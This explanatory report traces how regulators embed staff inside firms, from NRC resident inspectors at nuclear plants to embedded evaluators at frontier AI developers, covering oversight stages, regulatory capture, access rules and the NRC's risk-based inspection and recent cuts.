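# Regulators Inside Regulated Firms: From Liaison to Formal Audit

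## What staff placed inside a firm do, and the four stages

Some regulators place their own staff inside the firms they oversee. These embedded supervisors are assigned full-time to one firm and usually have a desk there. In the United States, embedded supervisors called resident inspectors have offices at every operating nuclear plant, and others called resident examiners work on the premises of the largest banks. Aviation regulators also assign inspectors to particular airlines and manufacturers.

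AI companies have also begun to let outsiders in, but most of the outsiders working inside them in 2026 were embedded evaluators, private assessors who have access to a developer's internal systems but hold no government office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such placements, which took place that year at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An embedded evaluator has only the powers the company agreed to, which makes the job quite different from a government inspector's, even where the working arrangements look the same.

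### A working day at Hope Creek

Amar Patel worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, as a resident inspector at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in southern New Jersey. After three and a half years in the job, he described his routine for the agency's public blog in *A Day in the Life of a Resident Inspector* (Patel, 2012).

He reaches his desk after a long walk through checkpoints with armed guards. At 7:30 he has a call with managers at the NRC's regional office about the state of the plant. To prepare, he either goes to the control room, where he talks to the operators, reads their logs and looks over the panels, or sits in on the company's "Plan of the Day" meeting. After the call, he and the senior resident inspector decide what to inspect. The Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's inspection programme for operating reactors,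 sets which inspections they must do and how often, but which ones they can do that day depends on the company's work schedule. An equipment problem can also upset the plan. If two similar jobs are under way, he picks the one that matters more for safety.

Patel's favourite part is the "walkdown", a walk through the plant to look at equipment and watch people work, which gives him many of his ideas for later inspections. Occasionally a worker brings him a concern, which he refers to the NRC's formal allegations process. He reports his findings to the company's managers at regular meetings, or immediately if a problem affects safety. The findings also go into a public report every quarter.

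This is a cheerful account from the agency's own blog, and an account of a bad year at a badly run plant would read differently. But the duties are not in doubt. A 2013 NRC picture booklet goes through the same morning almost step by step, and a 2022 NRC backgrounder lists the same tasks for the agency's roughly 150 residents, some of whom work at fuel factories and construction sites. Publicity material from the residents' employer cannot establish how well they perform those duties.

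### The four stages

Patel's day combines liaison, monitoring, periodic audit and ad hoc audit, which a regulator new to a firm would usually take up one at a time. These four stages differ in what staff may see, whether they issue findings (written conclusions about whether the firm meets a requirement), who sets the timetable, and what happens after staff find something wrong.

| Stage | What staff may see | Findings | Who sets the timetable | What follows |
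|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | What the firm chooses to show | None | Both sides, by arrangement | Better acquaintance, and a contact to call |
| Monitoring | Operations and data, continuously | Concerns, often spoken | The firm's operations; staff choose where to look | The firm fixes the problem, or staff take it to their superiors |
| Periodic audit | Whatever the standard covers | Written, against a stated standard | The regulator, as far as the firm's work allows | Correction, and penalties if the matter is serious |
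| Ad hoc audit | Whatever bears on the trigger | Written | An event, a threshold or a suspicion | Correction and penalties, with the cause of the trouble now in question |

At the liaison stage, staff learn how the firm works and pass information both ways. Patel's 7:30 call serves this purpose, although a resident inspector has far more access than a liaison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating AI models, is closer to a pure liaison. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. The comparison is imperfect, since CAISI does test models and has no staff embedded in the companies. But a voluntary agreement gives it no power to make a developer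 act on what it learns.

Monitoring begins when staff have standing access and no longer need an invitation. The resident inspectors described in the NRC backgrounder read logbooks, watch operators run the plant, observe tests and repairs, and check the company's records of past problems to see whether it fixed them. At this stage, an inspector can raise a concern, such as an odd reading, without citing a written standard. Most such questions presumably end with an answer or a repair.

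A periodic audit needs a standard, a schedule and a document at the end. On its careers page, *Resident Inspector*, the NRC says its quarterly reports are meant to make the basis for any finding or violation clear. The regulator only partly controls the schedule. The NRC acknowledges in its inspection manual that agency staff cannot control a plant's own schedule, so if the company postpones a job such as refuelling, the inspection waits and the agency does not count it as missed. Apart from such delays, a region may leave up to four inspection procedures undone in a year, no more than one of them at any single plant, and still report its basic programme as complete.

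An ad hoc audit starts in response to an event, as happened at Hope Creek thirteen years after Patel's post. One of the plant's four emergency diesel generators had problems on 31 January 2025 and again on 20 February. In February operators found water in the generator's lubricating oil and declared it inoperable. The company had taken steps after the January event, but a repeat so soon suggested that they had not worked. By 25 February the NRC (2025) had launched a special inspection into the generator's repeated failures.

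Writers use different terms for types of review, which can mislead readers. Charnock and colleagues call a review "ad hoc" if it happens when the developer wants one, and "event-based" if it follows an incident. They list unannounced spot checks separately, because these are unscheduled but have no trigger. The distinction matters because, as they point out, a developer who decides when to invite reviewers may invite them when it expects a good result. The firm can't choose the timing when an accident triggers the review.

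### How the stages accumulate

The later stages add to the earlier ones without replacing them. Patel still makes his morning call and walks the plant, but he now also carries out scheduled inspections and files quarterly reports. He can do liaison, monitoring and audit in a single morning.

The stages come in this order for a practical reason. Auditing a firm requires a standard that fits how the firm works, and the regulator at first doesn't know enough to write one. Any standard will also go out of date quickly while the firm's operations are still changing from month to month. Monitoring helps because staff who watch every day learn what is normal, and without that knowledge it is hard to tell which events deserve an unscheduled examination. The NRC relies on its resident inspectors in this way for its first evaluation when something goes wrong at a plant.

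Regulators can also cut back a stage, as the United States is doing with periodic audits of nuclear plants. In March 2026 the commission voted for a leaner oversight process. Together with changes from 2025 and others that are still proposals, the vote would cut the hours of basic scheduled inspection by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Two resident inspectors will still monitor each operating plant.

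The four-stage sequence describes practice, and there is no sign that regulators in nuclear power, banking or aviation treat it as official doctrine. The history of whole sectors does not always follow it either. The NRC started its resident programme in 1978 to improve an existing inspection programme, so reactors had visiting inspectors before resident ones. In banking, ad hoc audits came before government examiners took over the work. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published the results, and suspended or expelled those that failed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, cites this as a precedent for supervision by agreement. The sequence is a better guide to how the work of placed staff builds up within one firm than to how a whole industry came under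 supervision.

No known proposal for governing AI sets out the four stages in these words either, though several contain parts of them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers so that the federal government hears of dangers early, which would be liaison. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the NRC's full-time resident inspectors when discussing how to monitor organisations at high risk of doing forbidden research. Charnock and colleagues come nearest, because they treat timing, duration and the escalation of findings as separate choices, but they prefer the reverse order. They want continuous assessment now and accept periodic reviews, with follow-up after incidents, as a stopgap where evaluators are too few. They argue that AI systems change too fast to wait until a firm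 is mature enough to audit, and they seem right about the speed.

### Residence, assignment and power

The NRC's glossary entry *Resident Inspector* defines a resident as an inspector assigned full-time to one nuclear plant. Each site has at least two, with an office there. This definition combines physical residence with full-time assignment, which other regulators treat separately, and it omits legal power. People who call for "resident inspectors" at AI companies often mean only that inspectors should have an office on site.

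Assignment, residence and legal power can each exist without the others. British bank supervisors have mostly overseen large banks from the regulator's own building, so they are assigned to a bank but not resident there. The European Central Bank sends inspection teams into banks for a limited time, with a scope fixed in advance. The bank must give them a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems, as Charnock and colleagues note. These teams have legal power and a temporary desk but no permanent assignment. The evaluation organisation METR had one staff member on site at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, with a desk but no legal power.

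Legal power also has parts, and a supervisor may have some without the others. Access rights let staff see things even if the firm objects. Discretion lets them choose what to look at, as Patel does each morning when he weighs one job against another. Enforcement power lets them make something happen as a result. Patel has broad access and discretion, but the NRC, rather than Patel himself, decides on any problem serious enough for a penalty. Enforcement is more direct in American meat inspection. A slaughterhouse may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so an inspector can stop production by leaving.

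Most enforcement is milder than that. *Who Can Say No?* describes the bank supervisor's powers as a ladder that runs from a letter to the withdrawal of the licence, with the lower rungs used "a thousand times" for every use of the top one. The number is surely a figure of speech, but a bank does take the letter seriously because it knows the supervisor can withdraw its licence. Such power can also come from agreement rather than statute. The New York clearing house could expel a bank because its members had agreed that it could. Power based on agreement lasts only as long as the firm values the agreement, and embedded evaluators whose access rests on a chief executive's promise are all in this position. Wills, who argued in 2025 for government supervision of AI developers, would replace the promise with law.

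### What closeness buys, and what it costs

A regulator gains information and speed by putting people inside a firm. Patel picks up ideas on his walkdowns that no report would have given him, and workers can tell him things in passing. Charnock and colleagues expect the same at AI companies, where employees may tell someone down the corridor about a worry they have not raised with management. When an incident happens, staff inside the firm already know the systems and the people. But employees who know an assessor is listening may hold back or move a delicate conversation elsewhere.

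The larger problem is capture, which means that regulators come to serve the firm's interest over the public's. Career incentives can cause it. The firm is often the best-paying employer for someone who has spent years learning how it works, and an examiner who hopes for a job there has a reason to go easy on it. Shared outlook can also cause capture, even when the examiner hopes for no reward. A person who spends every working day among a plant's engineers may come to see risks as they do, out of respect for people who do know the plant better, and may never notice the change.

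The remedies differ because the routes do. To counter career incentives, US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from paid work for the banks they supervised. The NRC's rules mostly address shared outlook. A resident may stay at one plant for seven years at most, must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, and inspects other sites from time to time. The NRC said in its 2013 booklet that residents cannot socialise with plant employees, but in its 2022 backgrounder it only discourages them from social activities in which plant employees take part. Each of these rules sacrifices some closeness, and when a resident reaches the seven-year limit, the NRC must replace someone who has seven years' knowledge of the plant.

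Capture is hardest to see at the monitoring stage. If an inspector notices a problem and lets it pass, nobody outside the plant will know about it. A written audit at least leaves a document that someone else can check against the facts. This is another reason for regulators to add audits to monitoring, and to include outsiders in them. At Hope Creek, visiting specialists came almost every week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long proximity threatens an evaluator's independence, and suggest that the evaluator's colleagues outside the developer review the findings periodically.

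### Key assets

How closely a regulator should work with a firm, given the drawbacks of closeness, depends partly on what the firm holds. Key assets are things whose loss, theft or failure would harm the public, such as material usable in a nuclear weapon, the systems banks use to pay one another, or the model weights of a frontier developer. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* quotes Nevo and colleagues, who study the security of AI developers, on why weights need special protection. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training, and a thief may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

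When a firm mismanages an ordinary asset, it hurts mainly its owners and customers, and an audit some months later can still correct much of the harm. If someone steals a firm's model weights, the firm cannot get them back, and a later audit can only explain how the theft happened so that other firms can learn from it.

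## Nuclear plants, 1974 to 1999

In the 1970s the NRC inspected reactors mainly by sending inspectors from five regional offices. An operating plant typically had two visits a month, each lasting two to five days. One regional inspector kept track of everything at the site, and specialists in subjects such as welding or radiation protection checked their own fields.

Regional inspectors saw little of the plants at work. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) estimated that they spent about 25% of their working hours on inspection. They spent only a fifth of their time on site watching people do their jobs, and the rest reading documents. These figures suggest that an inspector watched a plant at work for about one working hour in twenty. The NRC therefore had to rely heavily on the owner's paperwork, a weakness that the General Accounting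 Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). NRC officials also told GAO that announcing a visit made little difference, because managers could usually predict the date.

### The trial and the choice that followed

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial of resident inspection in June 1974. It relocated two inspectors so that they could cover four reactor sites between them. When the trial ended in late 1976, the staff reported that inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better, and that the agency understood the plants' problems more clearly. The staff found no clear evidence that the inspectors had lost their objectivity, although a trial with only two inspectors could hardly settle that question.

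The NRC then compared four arrangements. It could keep inspectors near clusters of sites, as in the trial, or put at least one full-time at each site. It could also inspect plants around the clock while they were starting up or running, or add a permanent watch on the control room. The NRC chose one full-time inspector per site, which it estimated would more than double inspectors' time on site and cost only 30% more than the existing programme. It estimated that round-the-clock coverage would cost far more without making inspectors much more useful. GAO thought the criteria behind the comparison "very subjective".

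The NRC knew that the option it chose carried the greatest risk to objectivity of the four, because a lone inspector would deal with the same company every day. The trial offered little reassurance because it had tested a looser arrangement, in which inspectors divided their time between sites.

President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the commissioners approved the programme that June. The NRC planned to have 22 residents on site by the end of September 1978 but had only eight, mainly because it is hard to move families at short notice.

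### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The plant apparently had no resident inspector, since it is not on a list of the first twenty power plants with residents that accompanied Davis (1979), *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*, a staff paper sent to the commissioners that May. The NRC later planned to station seven residents there.

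The NRC's resident inspector programme predated the accident, which greatly enlarged it. In July 1979 the commissioners approved at least two residents for most sites, and the target for September 1980 rose from 76 inspectors to 157. The additional residents were to spend nearly all their time checking things for themselves, for example by confirming that valves and switches were in the right position after maintenance, or by following a safety test from the calibration of the instruments to the return of the equipment to service. By 1981 the NRC had residents at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

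GAO thought the NRC was moving too fast. Senior residents came from the ranks of experienced regional inspectors, so each posting weakened a regional office, and many of the junior residents were new to the agency. Residents got seven days on a simulator, compared with the two or three months normal for a trainee reactor operator. The simulator reproduced a Westinghouse reactor, so it was of limited use to inspectors assigned to another company's design. Because regional offices had quotas to fill, some sent inspectors to plants where people were willing to live, even though the worst-run plants needed them most.

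The NRC also had not decided what a resident should do in an accident. GAO asked officials what a resident in the control room should do on seeing a safety valve open that should be closed, or a system off that should be on. Something similar had happened at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Some officials said the resident should only observe, while others wanted the resident to do more. Nobody GAO consulted thought an inspector should take over the controls, since the company's operators were far better trained. An environmental group had asked in 1978 for residents to have authority to shut down an unsafe plant, but the NRC did not write that into its rules. The NRC held that the company was responsible for safety and that the inspector's job was to make sure the company met that responsibility.

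Residents did spend more time inspecting. Greher and colleagues put it at 53% of their working hours between October 1978 and June 1979, about double the regional figure. But much of that time still went on paperwork. Residents complained to the NRC that they had to work through procedures of a "cookbook nature", which left little time to look into problems they suspected. Some also spent about 15% of their week collecting the post. The NRC would not have it delivered to the plant in case the company tampered with it, so they drove to a post office that could be 25 miles away.

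### Inspection by phase, from permit to operation

What inspectors check also depends on the plant's stage of development. The NRC's inspection manual has five chapters, 2511 to 2515, one each for the period before the construction permit is issued, construction, preoperational testing, startup and operation. No other sector has set out so clearly how inspection should change as a site matures.

The NRC can examine a company before there is a plant to inspect, because an applicant for a construction permit must open its records, premises and activities to inspectors. This phase ends when the NRC grants the permit.

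Under the NRC's *Light Water Reactor Inspection Program*, inspectors judged whether a company was building its plant adequately. They spot-checked work in progress to see whether the builders followed the quality assurance programme, the company's own system for checking its work. Around 1980 regional inspectors visited two to four times a month, depending on the stage of construction. The NRC at first placed resident inspectors only at selected sites in the last three years of construction. After Three Mile Island it began to send them earlier, including to sites with known problems.

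In preoperational testing, the company tries out the plant's systems before it loads nuclear fuel. Inspectors study the test procedures, witness selected tests and review the results. They also check whether the company is ready to run the plant. From 1979 the NRC treated a reactor at this stage much like a working one and wanted the same number of resident inspectors there.

To grant the operating licence, the NRC must find that the company has substantially completed the plant as the permit required, and that there is reasonable assurance it can run the plant safely. Under the 2001 edition of chapter 2515, the NRC expects inspectors to have finished the preoperational programme by the time the licence takes effect. The company can then load fuel and raise the power in steps while inspectors watch the startup tests. The resident inspectors added after Three Mile Island were to witness part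 of every safety-related test in the preoperational and startup phases.

The inspection programme for operation also began with the licence, so it could overlap for a while with the startup programme. Around 1980 it combined the residents' daily presence with visits from regional specialists at least once a month. Inspectors checked some items at fixed intervals, such as the company's organisation and quality assurance every week. They had about a fifth of their time on site free to follow up concerns. Some regional offices tried having the resident carry out all the routine procedures alone, but this proved extremely difficult, and the NRC went back to dividing them between residents and regional staff.

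Five chapters of the manual applied to plants of this period, but there were only two formal licensing decisions, the construction permit and the operating licence. Between those decisions, a plant moved from one stage to the next as the company finished the work and passed the tests. The NRC later offered a combined licence, under which the commission must find that the finished plant meets the criteria in its licence. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia were licensed this way.

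These phases do not match the sequence from liaison to audit, because NRC inspectors could issue written findings from the start and never acted only as liaisons. The nuclear record supports the narrower claim that, as a plant came closer to operating, the NRC changed what it examined and moved from visits to permanent staff.

### The right to walk in

The NRC's access rule, *§ 50.70*, gives resident inspectors an office and the right to walk around the plant. Without that right, they would be little more than liaisons. The company must provide the office rent-free, in a place where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors, and pay for its heating, lighting and cleaning. Residents, and other inspectors likely to visit the plant, have "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and radiation requirements.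 Since 1988 the company has also had to make sure that nobody on its staff tells others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC adopted the first two parts in August 1979 after a dispute largely about floor space. Of the 26 comments on the draft, 16 called the space requirement excessive and ten objected to providing the space free, while only eight raised concerns about access. The draft set a minimum of 250 square feet. Commonwealth Edison replied that many of its department heads had less, and General Atomics compared providing a free office to quartering troops. The NRC turned the minimum into a suggestion but still made the companies pay for the space.

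Florida Power & Light raised a more serious objection, arguing that letting inspectors enter without a warrant would violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had ruled against such searches in *Marshall v. Barlow's* in 1978. Davis answered that every licence holder had agreed to inspection in advance, and that the court had made an exception for "pervasively regulated businesses", which he took to include nuclear power. He also rejected a suggestion that companies be allowed to read the inspectors' security files.

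Some companies tried to soften the rule in practice. One, citing safety and liability, told the NRC that it would provide inspectors with an escort after an entrance meeting, and that it might have to call in an escort if inspectors came outside working hours. An inspector who has to wait for an escort does not have the same access as a regular employee.

GAO had expected resident inspectors to make surprise visits less important, since a plant cannot prepare for someone who is always there. But plant staff could still warn one another that an inspector was coming. By March 1988 the NRC had proposed a ban on such warnings, after employees had used them to spoil unannounced inspections. Silberg (1988), in *Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of twelve utilities. He argued that if a resident asked a guard whether a colleague from the regional office had arrived, the guard would break the rule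 by answering truthfully. He also argued that managers have to know who is on site in an emergency. He wanted the ban to cover only deliberate announcements across much of the plant, and to exempt private conversations.

Silberg's examples show that the wording was too broad. But his alternative would have failed because it let staff warn the control room privately, which is enough to spoil an inspection. The NRC kept the broad wording, and the current rule contains none of the limits he proposed.

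An episode at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what inspectors might miss if staff knew they were coming. According to the NRC, an inspector in the control room during a night shift in June 1985 saw an operator sitting at the reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied that he had been asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. The NRC thought this showed poor judgment and a negative attitude to safety. A review of the plant's records would probably not have revealed the incident.

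### Guarding against capture

Before the first resident inspectors started work at the plants, a House of Representatives committee warned that daily contact with a company might impair an inspector's objectivity. It called this a natural result of the arrangement and said it did not doubt any inspector's integrity. GAO added that a resident inspector may defend the plant against outsiders, because criticism of the plant feels like criticism of the inspector.

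As its first precautions, the NRC chose experienced people as senior residents, did not send anyone to a plant whose owner had recently employed them, and limited tours to three to five years. Most regional and headquarters staff thought three years was about right, because a shorter stay would give residents too little time to use what they had learned and a longer one would make it harder to stay objective. The residents preferred three to five years.

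A code of conduct barred inspectors and their families from company social events, car pools and the plant's bus. In a small town with one large employer, this left some families with few people to socialize with. Many resident inspectors had also lost money on the move, $5,000 on average. GAO thought the code necessary but warned that it would make resident inspectors harder to recruit and keep. Isolation could also undermine objectivity, because an inspector cut off from the NRC has only the plant's staff for company. Other agencies with resident inspectors had consistently recommended giving each one a peer on site, and Greher and colleagues considered this perhaps the most effective safeguard. The second resident inspector partly filled that role, although a newly hired junior inspector was not much of a peer for a senior one.

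Regional supervisors were supposed to notice if a resident inspector began to lose independence. They telephoned almost every working day and listened for phrases such as "my licensee". But their workload had grown with the programme, and they found it difficult to visit, so they judged an inspector's independence mostly from what the inspector told them.

A separate performance appraisal team, which reported to headquarters rather than the regions, was meant to provide an outside check, including confirming that inspectors were objective. When GAO examined its work in 1979, the team was about two years old and had evaluated the management of five reactor sites, none of which had a resident inspector. The accident at Three Mile Island had drawn away some of its staff. Greher and colleagues acknowledged a few months later that the team had not yet tried to assess objectivity directly.

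They nevertheless reported "no clear evidence" that any inspector had lost objectivity. That finding is weak because the team set up to look for such evidence had not yet examined the question directly, and because Greher worked for the NRC office that ran the programme. A few of the NRC staff they interviewed believed that many residents had already lost their objectivity, because residents seemed to report fewer violations than regional inspectors did.

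Violation counts did not show whether residents had grown too close to the companies they inspected. GAO heard of one resident who had reported 14 violations in a year and another who had reported two. One official suggested that residents were going easy on the companies, while another thought they might be passing violations to regional inspectors to write up. NRC officials also disagreed about whether a resident who saw a violation coming should warn the company or wait and issue a citation. A resident who gave warnings would report fewer violations because the plant was complying better, so until the NRC decided which approach it wanted, a low count could reflect either leniency or effective inspection.

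The effect on safety was just as uncertain. In interviews with 62 employees of six utilities, a majority said staff took more care with an inspector on site, but they split about evenly on whether this made the plant safer. A few feared that attention to written detail would discourage people from thinking for themselves. GAO expected resident inspectors to improve safety, but it could not measure the improvement because the NRC had never set goals for its inspections.

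GAO examined the programme again, and the title of its report, *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), suggests that it was still dissatisfied with how the NRC ran it. In 2000 the NRC replaced its inspection programme for operating plants with one based on risk. It has kept the main safeguards, including a limit on tours, and its manual has a chapter on inspectors' objectivity, last revised in March 2025 (NRC, 2026).

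## Nuclear plants since 2000

In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it inspects poorly performing plants more. The agency had previously graded each plant about once every two years, and the grades had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. A poor grade could put a plant on the NRC's watch list, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency then did little more than observe. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the old scheme's last ten years.

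The NRC now rates every reactor each quarter, based partly on baseline inspections, which every plant gets regardless of its performance. Resident inspectors do some of these, and specialists from the regional office do the rest, alone or in teams. Baseline inspections took about 2,165 hours a year at each site when the process began and still took about 2,000 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the commissioners. The inspections cover seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, including emergency planning and the safety systems that would limit an accident.

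The other evidence comes from the plant's owner, which reports nearly 20 performance indicators every quarter (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011), including the number of unplanned shutdowns. The company collects the figures itself, and the NRC checks them.

### How a finding gets its colour

When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they first decide whether the problem is minor. The company must correct a minor problem, but the NRC does not normally write it up as a finding. The NRC assigns a colour to any more serious problem.

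For reactor equipment, the NRC assigns the colour according to how much the problem raised the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core. Suppose a backup pump would not have started at any time in the past three months. Analysts use a model of the chains of failures at the plant that could damage the core to compare the risk with the pump broken for those months to the risk if it had worked. The descriptions in the last column come from the NRC's *ROP Framework*.

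| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

Analysts cannot calculate a core damage figure for a gap in a security fence or an emergency plan, so the NRC uses set rules for those findings. It also gives each performance indicator one of the same four colours, based on fixed thresholds.

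### How colours lead to more inspection

The NRC enters the colours in a five-column table called the Action Matrix. A reactor starts in column one and moves to a higher column as its results get worse. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) reports that the regional office handles columns two and three, and headquarters becomes involved from column four.

| Column | What usually puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
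|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is Green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One or two White results | Inspects the cause and the company's correction |
| 3 | One Yellow, or several Whites in one area | Inspects more broadly, looking for related problems |
| 4 | Several Yellows, one Red, or repeated trouble in one area | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not permit the plant to operate |

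Because the matrix fixes the response in advance, a regional manager on good terms with a company has less room to be lenient. Before the matrix applies, inspectors still have to notice a problem, judge whether it is minor, and decide what to assume in the risk calculation.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Two years after the process began, the NRC rated Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, in column one. In March 2002, workers there found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held the water in.

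The resident inspectors knew of two signs of the leak: boric acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged with boric acid. GAO reported in 2004 that the inspectors had not realised such signs could point to a serious problem, and so had not fully reported them to NRC colleagues who might have recognised their importance.

An NRC task force found in September 2002 that the agency, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on lessons from similar leaks at other plants. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together the information it already had.

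The resident inspectors' actions can be explained without regulatory capture. Their daily access let them see the evidence, but they needed a corrosion specialist to explain what it meant. The NRC's colour ratings could not have revealed the problem either, since the NRC only assigns a colour to a problem it has already recognised.

### How an event brings in a team

After a serious event, the NRC decides whether to send a team under Management Directive 8.3, which it last revised in May 2023 (NRC, 2023). The directive provides for three kinds of team. A special inspection team is the smallest and may consist of a single expert from the region. An augmented inspection team can add people from headquarters, other regions or contractors. An incident investigation team is for the most serious events.

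The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) sets out how staff choose between them. They start with eight screening questions, such as whether the event involved a significant loss of integrity in the fuel or its barriers, or repeated failures of safety equipment, as with the diesel generator at Hope Creek. If any answer is yes, a risk analyst in the regional office estimates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the event and whatever equipment was out of service at the time. Unlike the yearly figure behind a finding's colour, this probability treats the event as certain.

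The guidance recommends no extra inspection when the estimate is below one in a million. As the estimate rises towards one in a thousand, the recommendation moves from a special inspection to an augmented team and then to an incident investigation. The ranges overlap on purpose, because in the first days nobody knows exactly what happened and the estimate may be badly wrong. Where they overlap, managers can choose the larger team if the event was confusing or could happen at other plants. The estimate also helps them decide how many inspectors to send and what expertise the team needs. The head of the regional office can order a special inspection independently, but has to contact headquarters if the estimate reaches one in 100,000.

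Some events have no useful risk estimate, so the guidance lists them separately. Staff must consider an incident investigation if an intruder gets into the protected area, and a special inspection if a plant cannot find a piece of nuclear fuel.

The NRC assigns its most independent investigators to the most serious events. Members of a special or augmented team may already have inspected the plant, but members of an incident investigation team must, as far as possible, have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting it. They report to the NRC's top staff official rather than the region, normally within 45 days, and NRC rules require them to ask whether the agency's own work before the event was adequate. At Davis-Besse, such a team would have examined the work of the resident inspectors and their supervisors.

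### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2016

On 31 March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One while contractors were using it to move a 525-ton stator, the stationary part of a generator, out of Unit 1. The stator fell about 30 feet, killing one worker, injuring eight, and damaging safety equipment that served both of the plant's reactors. The NRC found that Entergy, which ran the plant, had approved the crane's design without the detailed drawings and calculations its own procedures required.

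The regional office concluded that the event met two of the screening criteria, because several systems needed to deal with it had failed and the same thing might happen elsewhere. Based on these criteria and an estimate of the core damage probability, the office decided to send an augmented inspection team, as the NRC later recorded.

Follow-up inspectors finished their work in February 2014, and the next month the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2014) proposed a Red finding for one reactor and a Yellow for the other. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Role of Regulation in Nuclear Plant Safety #11*, the NRC had calculated a conditional core damage probability of 3.8 in 10,000 for Unit 1. The risk estimates depended heavily on how likely workers were to diagnose the problem and restore cooling in time. Entergy argued that both findings should be White, and for one of them it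 relied on three recovery procedures to reach a figure of 1.8 in a million. The NRC settled on Yellow for both reactors.

The difference mattered because one White finding would have put a reactor in column two. Follow-up work then found a second problem, with the seals meant to protect the plant from flooding, and the NRC issued another Yellow finding in January 2015. The two findings moved the plant from column one to column four, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported. The NRC then planned a 3,000-hour inspection of everything Entergy did to keep the plant safe, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. That is about a year and a half of baseline inspection at the usual rate.

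Inspectors finished the on-site part of the inspection on 26 February 2016, nearly three years after the crane fell, and the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016) reported the results that June. The NRC had sent its first team quickly, but it took far longer to agree on how serious the event was and to examine the company. The flood seals, which had nothing to do with the crane, also show why an ad hoc audit should look beyond the event that prompted it.

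### Vogtle, from construction to operation

A new reactor enters the Reactor Oversight Process before it has any operating record. During construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, the NRC inspected them under a separate programme. On 3 August 2022, the NRC found that Unit 3 met all the criteria in its combined licence. This allowed the company to load fuel, and the NRC moved the reactor to operating oversight. Unit 4 reached the same point on 28 July 2023.

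Neither reactor was in commercial operation yet. Unit 3 began commercial operation on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024. Operating inspections therefore overlapped with the startup tests, as they had at older plants.

GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* lists Unit 3, which had not yet started a chain reaction, among the 87 of 93 reactors that earned the top rating for 2022. A top rating for a new plant therefore means only that inspectors have found no problem worse than Green so far, and is weak evidence of how the company will run a working reactor.

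### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the building of advanced reactors, Congress asked the NRC to look for savings. Section 507 required a report on how the agency could improve its inspections. President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

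The NRC made its first changes on 1 July 2025, without needing a vote by the commissioners. Each inspection procedure gives a range for how many items inspectors should check, such as 16 to 24 areas for fire protection. Regions had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and maximum, and the NRC now told them to aim for the minimum. It also made cybersecurity inspections less frequent and removed one member from its largest engineering team.

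In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger cuts. The NRC paper compares the hours planned at a typical site at the start of 2025 with the hours under the new programme:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Event follow-up, indicators and the company's handling of problems | 327 | 165 |
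| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

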